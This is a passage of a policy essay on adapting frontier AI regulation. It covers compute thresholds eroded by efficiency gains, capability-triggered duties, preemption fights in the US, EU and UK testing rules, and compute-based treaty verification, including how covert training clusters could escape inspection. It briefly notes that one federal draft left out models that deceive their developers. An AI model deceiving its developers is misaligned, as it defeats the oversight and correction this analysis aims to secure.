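Legal predictability is an argument for leaving the compute threshold alone. For example, a developer might budget in January for a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 in March, the developer would owe a risk assessment it had not planned for. Raising the threshold would cause less trouble, but a provider that had just spent millions on compliance would have wasted some money that a rival saved by delaying.

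The Commission could avoid most of this by applying a new figure only to training runs that start at least six months after publication. Predictability is therefore a better reason to give notice than to keep an outdated figure.

The Commission could easily have moved the threshold the wrong way, which is a stronger reason for caution. Suppose it had raised the threshold to 10^26 operations in late 2025. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models took fewer operations than that. The Act would no longer have presumed that those models posed systemic risk, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The Commission could still have classified them based on their abilities, but it would have had to gather evidence for each model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known in 2025 that most of these models would fall below 10^26, so a regulator that can change a threshold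 quickly also needs private data from developers to set it well.

Numbers in guidelines are easier to change. The Commission's guidelines use a separate compute figure to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The final version sets this figure at 10^23, ten times the draft figure (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The change needed no vote in Parliament or the Council, but the guidelines aren't binding, so a company could challenge the figure in court.

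### What delay costs

Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would start 18 months after enactment. Suppose Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into such a law. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, the number of operations needed for a given ability falls over 18 months by a factor of

6^1.5 ≈ 14.7

By the date the threshold takes effect, a developer could reach the ability that once took 10^26 operations with about 6.8 × 10^24, so the threshold would be about 15 times too high to cover that ability.

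This calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the estimated past rate, that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls as fast as the average for the benchmarks behind the estimate, that the developer knows the best methods, and that nobody changes the threshold in the meantime. Efficiency could improve more slowly or more quickly than this. If it improved threefold a year, the threshold would be about 5 times too high after 18 months. If automated research doubled the estimated pace, those 18 months would bring three years of gains, and the threshold would be 216 times too high.

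The same formula gives a rough price for other legal delays.

| Delay | Where it arises | Threshold too high by, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Normal time for Parliament and Council to object to a delegated act | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | Interval between SB 53's reviews | 3 times | 6 times |
| 18 months | Start of most measures in the SAFE draft | 5 times | 15 times |
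| 4 years | Interval between full evaluations of the AI Act | 81 times | 1,296 times |

Delay also gives a new regulator time to hire staff and companies time to prepare. Congress could keep the 18 months and avoid most of the loss by telling the agency to set the number a month or two before the duties begin. It could also choose a measure that stays meaningful as training gets cheaper, such as a test of what a model can do.

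If efficiency had improved sixfold a year since December 2023, an ability that then took 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would take about 4.6 × 10^22 three years later. That is below the 10^23 figure in the Commission's guidelines, so a model with the ability negotiators had in mind might not look like a general-purpose model by compute alone. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to exclude models that had fallen behind, while a government worried about a fixed danger would want a much lower one. A legislature has to choose between these aims before it can sensibly delegate the setting of the threshold.

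### Reviews and moving definitions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains why a law should allow changes to more than its numerical thresholds. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the work and published the report in June 2025 without endorsing any bill.

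The report identifies two weaknesses of all thresholds. Risk usually rises gradually, but a threshold treats models just above and just below it very differently. Legislators also have to choose something they can measure, which may not be the thing they worry about. Both weaknesses get worse as the technology changes, so the report recommends that thresholds be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification" and that officials be able to replace the measure as well as its value.

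A training-compute threshold cannot capture the gains from letting a model reason for longer, however often an agency revises the number. The European Commission could probably address this only in part, because Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets it amend the thresholds and supplement "benchmarks and indicators" but does not clearly let it stop using compute as a criterion.

The report recommends choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt companies by size, one meant to prevent misuse could use test results, and one meant to address large-scale disruption could count a model's users. The report recommends using compute at most as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also propose. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Those who discussed thresholds broadly agreed that they must change over time, but disagreed about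 whether compute thresholds were necessary or of little value.

SB 53 followed only part of this advice. In its yearly review, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass before they take effect. If the department recommended a lower threshold in its first report, due by 1 January 2027, and the governor signed a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At sixfold a year, the recommended figure would be six times too high by then.

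The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to check every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changes, but its first full report on the law is not due until August 2029. A review with a set date still has one advantage over Article 51(3), because the Californian department has to address whether the rules need changes, while Article 51(3) lets the Commission avoid the question by saying nothing.

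Maldonado would prefer that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities that make a model dangerous, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly. This would be faster than SB 53's procedure, because CAISI could act on its own findings. But Maldonado also wants the category to stay small and cover "today's technological frontier", which would exclude models whose dangerous abilities had become common. CAISI could address this by raising the definition's threshold only for duties that concern new and unknown abilities, while keeping a fixed test for each danger it already understands.

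### Codes and standards

To keep a law current, a legislature can write a short general duty and leave the details to a document that experts can revise. The EU's code of practice took about nine months to write. Formal standards have taken much longer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and their slow progress had helped to delay the high-risk rules.

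The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. Providers of those models still have only the code, which is easier to update than a standard but doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a standard would. If the code goes out of date, the duty in Article 55 remains.

### Duties that wait for a capability

A law can include duties that apply only once a model has a specified capability. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes "if-then" triggers for government bodies that use AI. A given capability or pattern of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or even suspension. Xavier wants rules that work whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates, because nobody can rule out any of the three.

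The same method could work for developers. Suppose a law required outside security audits once any model broke into a replica company network in at least 10 of 100 attempts without human help. The requirement would take effect the day a model reached 10 successes, without a new bill, and if none ever did, no one would have to pay for an audit. Developers would also know years ahead what they might have to do, which they wouldn't if an agency had open-ended power to add requirements.

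However, the trigger works only if the legislature foresees the danger and someone reports that it has arrived. *The California Report* warns that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened under an earlier New York AI law. A developer could run 100 attempts with poor tools, count nine successes and continue because the result was below the threshold. The trigger would work better if a government tester's result also counted, or if one developer crossing the threshold started the duty for every company with a comparable model.

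Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should be able to block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue. But it suggests that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach" and adapt it as models improve and independent evaluators mature. *The California Report* gives similar advice on incident reporting, where officials would start with a narrow list of harms, review the reports they receive, and widen the list if necessary.

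Starting with light rules lets a regulator learn while it has little power to do damage, and it would be a mistake to give inexperienced testers the final word on every release. But the stricter second stage may never come, because by the time models are more dangerous, their developers will also be richer and better able to resist new rules. A legislature could reduce this risk by writing both stages into the first law. For example, a requirement for pre-release approval could take effect automatically once government testers confirmed a specified biological or cyber capability, unless the legislature voted to stop it. Opponents of the requirement, rather than its supporters, would then have to win a vote.

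### Borrowing from bank regulation

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, an international agreement called Basel III added a counter-cyclical buffer, which is extra capital that regulators can require when lending grows unusually fast and release when conditions worsen. The buffer is usually capped at 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion for a bank with €200 billion of such assets. The main signal regulators use is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far a country's ratio of credit to national income has risen above its long-run trend.

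Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a version for AI models that companies use internally. Safety requirements would tighten when capabilities surge across the industry and relax when progress slows. The signal would be a Capability Surge Index with three inputs:

- the recent growth in the leading laboratories' combined "effective compute-at-risk"
- any model's crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold that officials announced in advance
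- the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents

For a single model, effective compute-at-risk is

training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. In Mehta's example, a research agent took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25. But its developer disclosed only part of what the agent has access to, so officials use the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the strictest tier, though it might have been placed in a lower one if the developer had disclosed more.

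The tier determines the safeguards. Mehta's example requires 1,000 hours of adversarial testing. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access, so the developer's 1,680 hours count as only 588. The developer would have to isolate the agent from most outside networks, stop expanding its use and submit to an independent evaluation.

Suppose the leading laboratories' combined score rises by 50 percent in one quarter, after rising by about 15 percent in each of the previous four. Officials would have to respond publicly. They might raise the testing requirement from 1,000 hours to 1,500, so this developer would need another 912 weighted hours instead of 412. If growth fell back to 15 percent, they could return to 1,000. Officials would not have to follow the index, just as bank regulators do not have to follow the credit-to-GDP gap, but they would have to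 justify ignoring it. A model that crossed an announced danger threshold could trigger stricter controls immediately, regardless of the quarterly trend.

Officials could not calculate such an index reliably today because they would need confidential figures from every leading laboratory and a common way to score autonomy and reach. Mehta acknowledges that banks took decades to build the reporting systems behind comparable measures of how institutions affect each other, and that the AI equivalents do not yet exist. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot to begin collecting the data, partly because no American agency has the authority to demand it.

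The formula also has a flaw that better data wouldn't fix. Because it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system, every model could become twice as autonomous without changing its score. The combined figure would then miss the industry-wide surge it is meant to detect. The tests of AI agents might detect such a surge, so officials should probably give them more weight than the compute figure.

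The comparison with banking has other limits, several of which Mehta discusses. An auditor can't check a model's capability against a balance sheet. Credit cycles last years, but AI capabilities can jump within weeks. If a bank's buffer proves too small, a central bank can lend it money, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous AI system that has spread. A pause in progress doesn't make existing models safer. During a pause, officials could reasonably relax the extra testing they had imposed to keep up with rapid change, but they should keep the safeguards that models' existing abilities require.

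### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Mehta recommends such clauses because a regulator with deep access to AI companies could itself become dangerous. A later government might use safety reports to spy on companies, demand hidden access to their models or punish firms it disliked. If the regulator's powers lapsed every few years, that government would have to win a vote to keep them.

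The Commission's power to amend the AI Act has a weaker sunset clause. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Stricter clauses, which end rules unless lawmakers renew them, can remove protections that are still needed. In July 2023, US federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed because Congress did not renew them in time, and inspections stopped even though the plants were as dangerous as before.

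For frontier AI, it would be safer to let the most intrusive powers expire while leaving the basic duties in place. If a power to block releases lapsed during a deadlock in Congress, developers would still have to test their models and report serious incidents.

### Skill, capture, courts and stability

Agencies may lack the skill to revise technical rules well. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit, for example, must test models as well as reconsider thresholds. Codes help most with this problem because outside experts do much of the drafting. Duties with a precise trigger also require less judgement from officials when they are applied, though someone still has to run the tests.

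Codes do less to prevent capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The outside experts with the most relevant knowledge often work for the companies or hope to. Even an imprecise published reference point, such as Mehta's index, helps more, because a regulator that relaxed the rules during an obvious surge would have to explain why. Scheduled reviews have a similar effect if the agency must publish its evidence. Mehta also recommends public records of private meetings and a waiting period before officials can take jobs at laboratories.

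American courts might strike down a very broad power to change the rules. Congress may delegate decisions if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court has usually applied this test generously. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political significance, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A law authorising CAISI to impose whatever rules it thought necessary would likely be challenged. A power to move a compute threshold within the range 10^24 to 10^26 on stated evidence would be much safer from challenge, as would a conditional duty that Congress had written itself. EU law sets a comparable limit by allowing the Commission to amend only non-essential parts of an act.

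Companies also need rules to stay stable long enough to plan a training run. Conditional duties and scheduled reviews suit them best because companies can anticipate both. A definition that moves with the frontier is the hardest to plan around, since a developer may not know how good its rivals' unreleased models are. Notice periods make any of these provisions easier to plan for, but they also delay changes. If the appropriate compute threshold falls by a factor of six each year, a threshold set with six months' notice will be about 2.4 times too high when it takes effect.

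The strongest objection is that a power to tighten rules can usually also be used to loosen them. Governments and companies have mostly pressed the Commission to use Article 51(3) to cover fewer models. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 under a provision that allows limits on duties for some high-risk AI systems where other product laws give equivalent protection. The Council of the EU (2026) says the aim is to ease compliance and reduce duplication, which is sensible, and the amendment forbids any reduction in overall protection. But the legislature set a deadline for using this power and none for updating the compute threshold.

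A floor would limit how far officials could loosen the rules. Banks may use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, but under the latest Basel standards the result can't be less than 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. Similarly, a frontier AI law could let an agency tighten a requirement by publishing notice, but require a legislative vote to weaken it below its original level.

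Such a floor would make mistakes harder to correct. If a required test turned out to be useless, companies might have to run it for years before the legislature removed it. Mehta thinks rules that visibly relax in calm periods are also more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. A legislature could meet both concerns by fixing the level of protection in the statute and letting the agency replace any test once it had published evidence that the new one was at least as good.

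## Overlapping jurisdictions and international agreements

If Heron's provider were based in San Francisco, it would have to follow California's law, New York's and Illinois's laws when it offered Heron in those states, and the EU's AI Act when it sold Heron in Europe. A federal statute might replace the state laws or add to them. The rule that prevails where these laws overlap also determines who can respond when models become more capable.

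### Federal floors and ceilings

In the United States, a valid federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. For example, a federal draft of June 2026 would have given developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Developers would still have to meet New York's deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

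If federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, a state can respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked, and other states can copy a rule that works. If federal law instead bars states from setting stricter rules, companies have one set of rules to follow, but only the federal government can update them.

The best argument for federal law is that states lack the capacity to run a complicated system. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Illinois requires audits but didn't explicitly give any agency the power to write rules for them. Since developers pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. He also notes that xAI satisfies California's law with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. A federal agency could license auditors and set a minimum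 quality for frameworks.

That is a good argument for a federal law but a weak one for a ceiling, because Congress could create the agency and still let states go further. Companies' complaint about a patchwork is fair when states require duplicate paperwork or count compute differently, but often a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. California's SB 53 can also reduce duplication by letting the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to its own.

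### US preemption from 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, President Trump sought to limit such laws by executive order instead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and argues that 50 different regimes would be hardest on start-ups.

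An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to pressure states. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

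The order criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination but doesn't mention SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. New York and Illinois completed their own frontier laws in 2026 despite the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes as a 269-page framework. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, it would have made most of the state laws' duties federal and added licensed auditors. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million.

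The federal duties were stronger than the state ones in some ways and weaker in others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An incident did not have to cause actual harm to be reportable under the draft, so the draft might have covered the Hugging Face hack. But it left out models that deceive their developers, and it applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The developer in the earlier example, which had a mediocre model and $40 million in revenue, would probably have lost its state duty to publish a transparency report without gaining a federal one.

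Supporters and critics disagreed about how many state laws the ceiling would remove. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) mentions two California laws, on training data summaries and on watermarks, in addition to the three frontier laws that the draft would "federalize". It also emphasises that state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules.

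Bullock expects courts to go further, because in similar cases they have considered a law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on child-safe chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

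He is mainly concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have passed frontier AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so he fears that preemption would lock in rules that suited the models of 2026. To help the law adapt, the draft would have had CAISI recommend changes to key definitions every year from 2028 and allowed the Commerce Department to write rules. These measures would have helped with an outdated definition, but a new danger might require a duty that only Congress could create. The three-year limit would at least have returned power to the states if Congress did nothing.

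Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It narrowed the ceiling to the catastrophic risks the bill addressed, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the new version.

But the narrower ceiling had no expiry date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the private audit market would take years to set up. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027 and the first federal audits had begun two years later, Illinois's audits, due from January 2028, would never have started. No developer would have had to undergo an audit in 2028. ARI wants states to keep their full authority until a strong federal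 framework is operating. A bill could do this by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

The July bill also combined a ceiling on state rules with better coverage. It tied coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This spending test would have avoided the main weakness of the states' compute threshold, but states could not have fixed the test if it had later proved inadequate.

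Hashim and colleagues report that by December none of the main proposals (Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft) would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The change may lose some political support. Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though she says they are still talking.

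| Measure | Effect on state frontier laws | Duration | Who could add a new duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but pressure through lawsuits and funding | Until a president revokes it | States or Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling on laws about model development | Three years | Congress; states after three years |
| Original FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling on laws about the catastrophic risks it covers | No expiry | Congress |
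| The three proposals of late 2026 | Stronger state laws remain | Not applicable | States or Congress |

### How EU rules reach foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Open-source providers are exempt from the requirement to appoint a representative unless their model poses systemic risk.

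Whether the EU's rules apply therefore depends on where a company offers its model, not where it trained it. They cover a Chinese developer that sells access to a firm in Berlin. A developer can avoid the rules by not offering its model in Europe. In 2024, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model withheld usage rights from people and companies based in the EU.

Downloadable models complicate jurisdiction. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for that market, the European Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. A small European firm could then have to assess the risks of a model it didn't train, without the evidence it needs.

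EU rules can help other countries adapt to more capable models, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. If the AI Office persuaded American developers to test for a new danger before a European launch, American users would benefit even if Congress had done nothing. However, the EU relies mainly on fines and control over access to its market. These work well against a company with large European sales, but much less well against one that publishes its model's parameters from abroad and has no assets in Europe.

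### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

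Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. METR, a private American organisation, did examine the model before its release, so the tester's nationality mattered more here than whether it was a government body.

Seventeen days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Reuters, in a story the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to requests for comment.

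The American policy had a sensible aim, because a model that finds weaknesses in software could help an attacker who obtained it from a careless tester. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If each government needed 30 days, testing in turn rather than at the same time would increase the total from 30 days to 60. A developer that didn't want to wait would probably release the model before the British finished.

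A British law could require companies to give the institute access to their models before sale, but it could not bind the US government. In June the US government used export controls to keep Anthropic's most capable models from foreign nationals. If it did so again, Anthropic could not give the institute access without breaking US law, and would have to keep the model out of Britain. The institute therefore needs consent from Washington as well as from the companies.

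Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise to share more information about frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This could reduce duplicated work, but it doesn't give either country's institute access to a model, because none of the seven frontier developers on Sexton's list has its headquarters in Britain or Canada. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) relayed reports that the British government was also preparing to call for international regulation.

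### What international instruments require

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks to all three. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

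The Council of Europe's convention on AI places duties on governments, which can choose how to deal with private companies. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. It has no capability thresholds and doesn't require tests for catastrophic risk. A state could comply fully while a company there trained a very dangerous model for its own use. Signing the convention doesn't oblige a government to carry it out, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

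In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for it. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. No company has to take part, and the framework has no penalties for poor answers.

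The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI, and governments don't have to act on what either produces. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

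The AI summits have produced declarations instead of treaties. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made voluntary promises to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The next summit took place in New Delhi a year later.

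The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which a group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. A second edition followed in 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which has probably helped governments with very different policies to support it.

Scientific reports can keep up with new models better than a treaty can, because they can be updated every year without a parliamentary vote. But a government that learns of a danger from a report still has to pass its own law to address it. None of these instruments limits how capable a model may become or gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a developer's premises.

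### China's approach

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular services. Providers of public chatbots must file with the regulator before launch. Later rules cover chatbots that imitate human relationships and the labelling of AI-generated content, and in May 2026 the authorities issued policy guidance on agents. This approach lets officials respond to a new product without amending one large law, but a model that nobody offers to the public may fall outside all of the rules.

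The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, is broader but not binding. The committee published it in September 2024 and released a second version a year later. It lists technical and social risks and matches them with safeguards. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles and suggested grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is, and how widely it has spread. Officials could later turn parts of the framework into binding rules or standards.

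On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the proposal covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

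These controls would limit what leaves China but not what Chinese companies train. They could also complicate testing abroad. A foreign institute could probably still query a restricted model over the internet, but it might need Chinese approval to install a copy on its own secure computers.

China has also been building institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes include promoting "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, which is much vaguer than a limit on any developer. In a statement, the chair of the accompanying conference called for early warning systems and international crisis management.

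These events appear in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of global governance by Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The three lead an AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and from foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. The survey states that it doesn't represent any country's position, so it is better evidence of what Chinese and foreign experts can agree on than of what the Chinese government would accept.

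Its main new evidence is an assessment of how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. The researchers used public information available by 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators in six areas. These indicators were built up from 130 more detailed ones. The top two of the five grades, S and A, mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
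|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40 percent |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About one-quarter |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30 percent |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About one-fifth |

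The 24 countries are much better prepared to write rules than to carry them out. Only about five have stable ways to restrict the deployment of a dangerous system, and about six have stable ways to report incidents. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the middle-income and poorer ones, though the poorest group contained only three countries, too few to generalize from.

The method gives credit for public evidence, so it may underrate a government that tests models well in secret and overrate one that publishes plans it never carries out. It also doesn't show whether an institution works. For example, Britain's institute could earn a high grade for adversarial testing in August and still fail to get access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

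### What a binding agreement would limit

A binding agreement on advanced AI could limit the compute used for each training run, the number of chips in each country, the abilities of finished models, or research that makes models more capable. Ideally it would limit abilities, because they cause the harm. But inspectors would then need access to each country's best models, which are commercial and military secrets. The United States delayed such access even for a close ally.

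Qiao and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions start with joint work on evaluation methods and gradually move towards accepting each other's results. For verification, they propose that outsiders review companies' written commitments, test how systems behave, and explore technical checks such as chips whose past activity can be verified.

Most verification proposals focus on chips, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would compare the chips they found there with sales records and electricity use.

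This could work because a large training run needs so many chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Over 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town.

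Counting errors could still matter. If a country had two million such chips and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the 20,000 they missed could complete the same run in about five months.

### If frontier models need fewer chips

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train worries some supporters of international agreements. On 5 December, the forum user backslashN called it "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough to exploit these methods, publishing them would help anyone with a hidden cluster.

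The table starts with an ability that first takes 10^26 operations to train and applies the earlier estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold a year. It assumes a 100-day run on H100s.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

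A satellite might reveal a new 40-megawatt data centre, but 130 chips would fit in an ordinary office building. Newer chips would make the cluster even smaller.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect on a treaty depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If matching Claude Fable 5 still takes about 10^26 operations, as he estimates, an agreement signed now could make an attempt to build the most dangerous models detectable, though its compute limit would have to fall as methods improved.

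Supporters can also propose a much lower limit from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen such chips would need more than two years to perform the 4.6 × 10^23 operations in the table's last row. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor many universities and ordinary businesses. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which would slow the decline shown in the table. But research is much harder to verify than chips, because ideas don't use electricity that inspectors could detect.

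Another reply is that a secret developer must run its model as well as train it. If a model has 400 billion parameters and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, running 100,000 copies would take at least 10,000 H100s, which inspectors might notice. This argument is stronger for large-scale use than for secret research, since 500 copies could run on about 50 H100s.

Monitoring can be useful even if it misses some chips. A government planning to cheat would have to keep engineers, suppliers and intelligence agencies from exposing the project until it finished. If other countries usually discovered such projects within six months, they would have time to respond to a training run that took a year, but often not to one that took only 100 days.

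A third commenter in the same discussion, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion than backslashN that a pause can't last as long if covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed. Governments might then use a short agreement to complete specific safety work and renew it only while inspectors could still find the smallest cluster that mattered.
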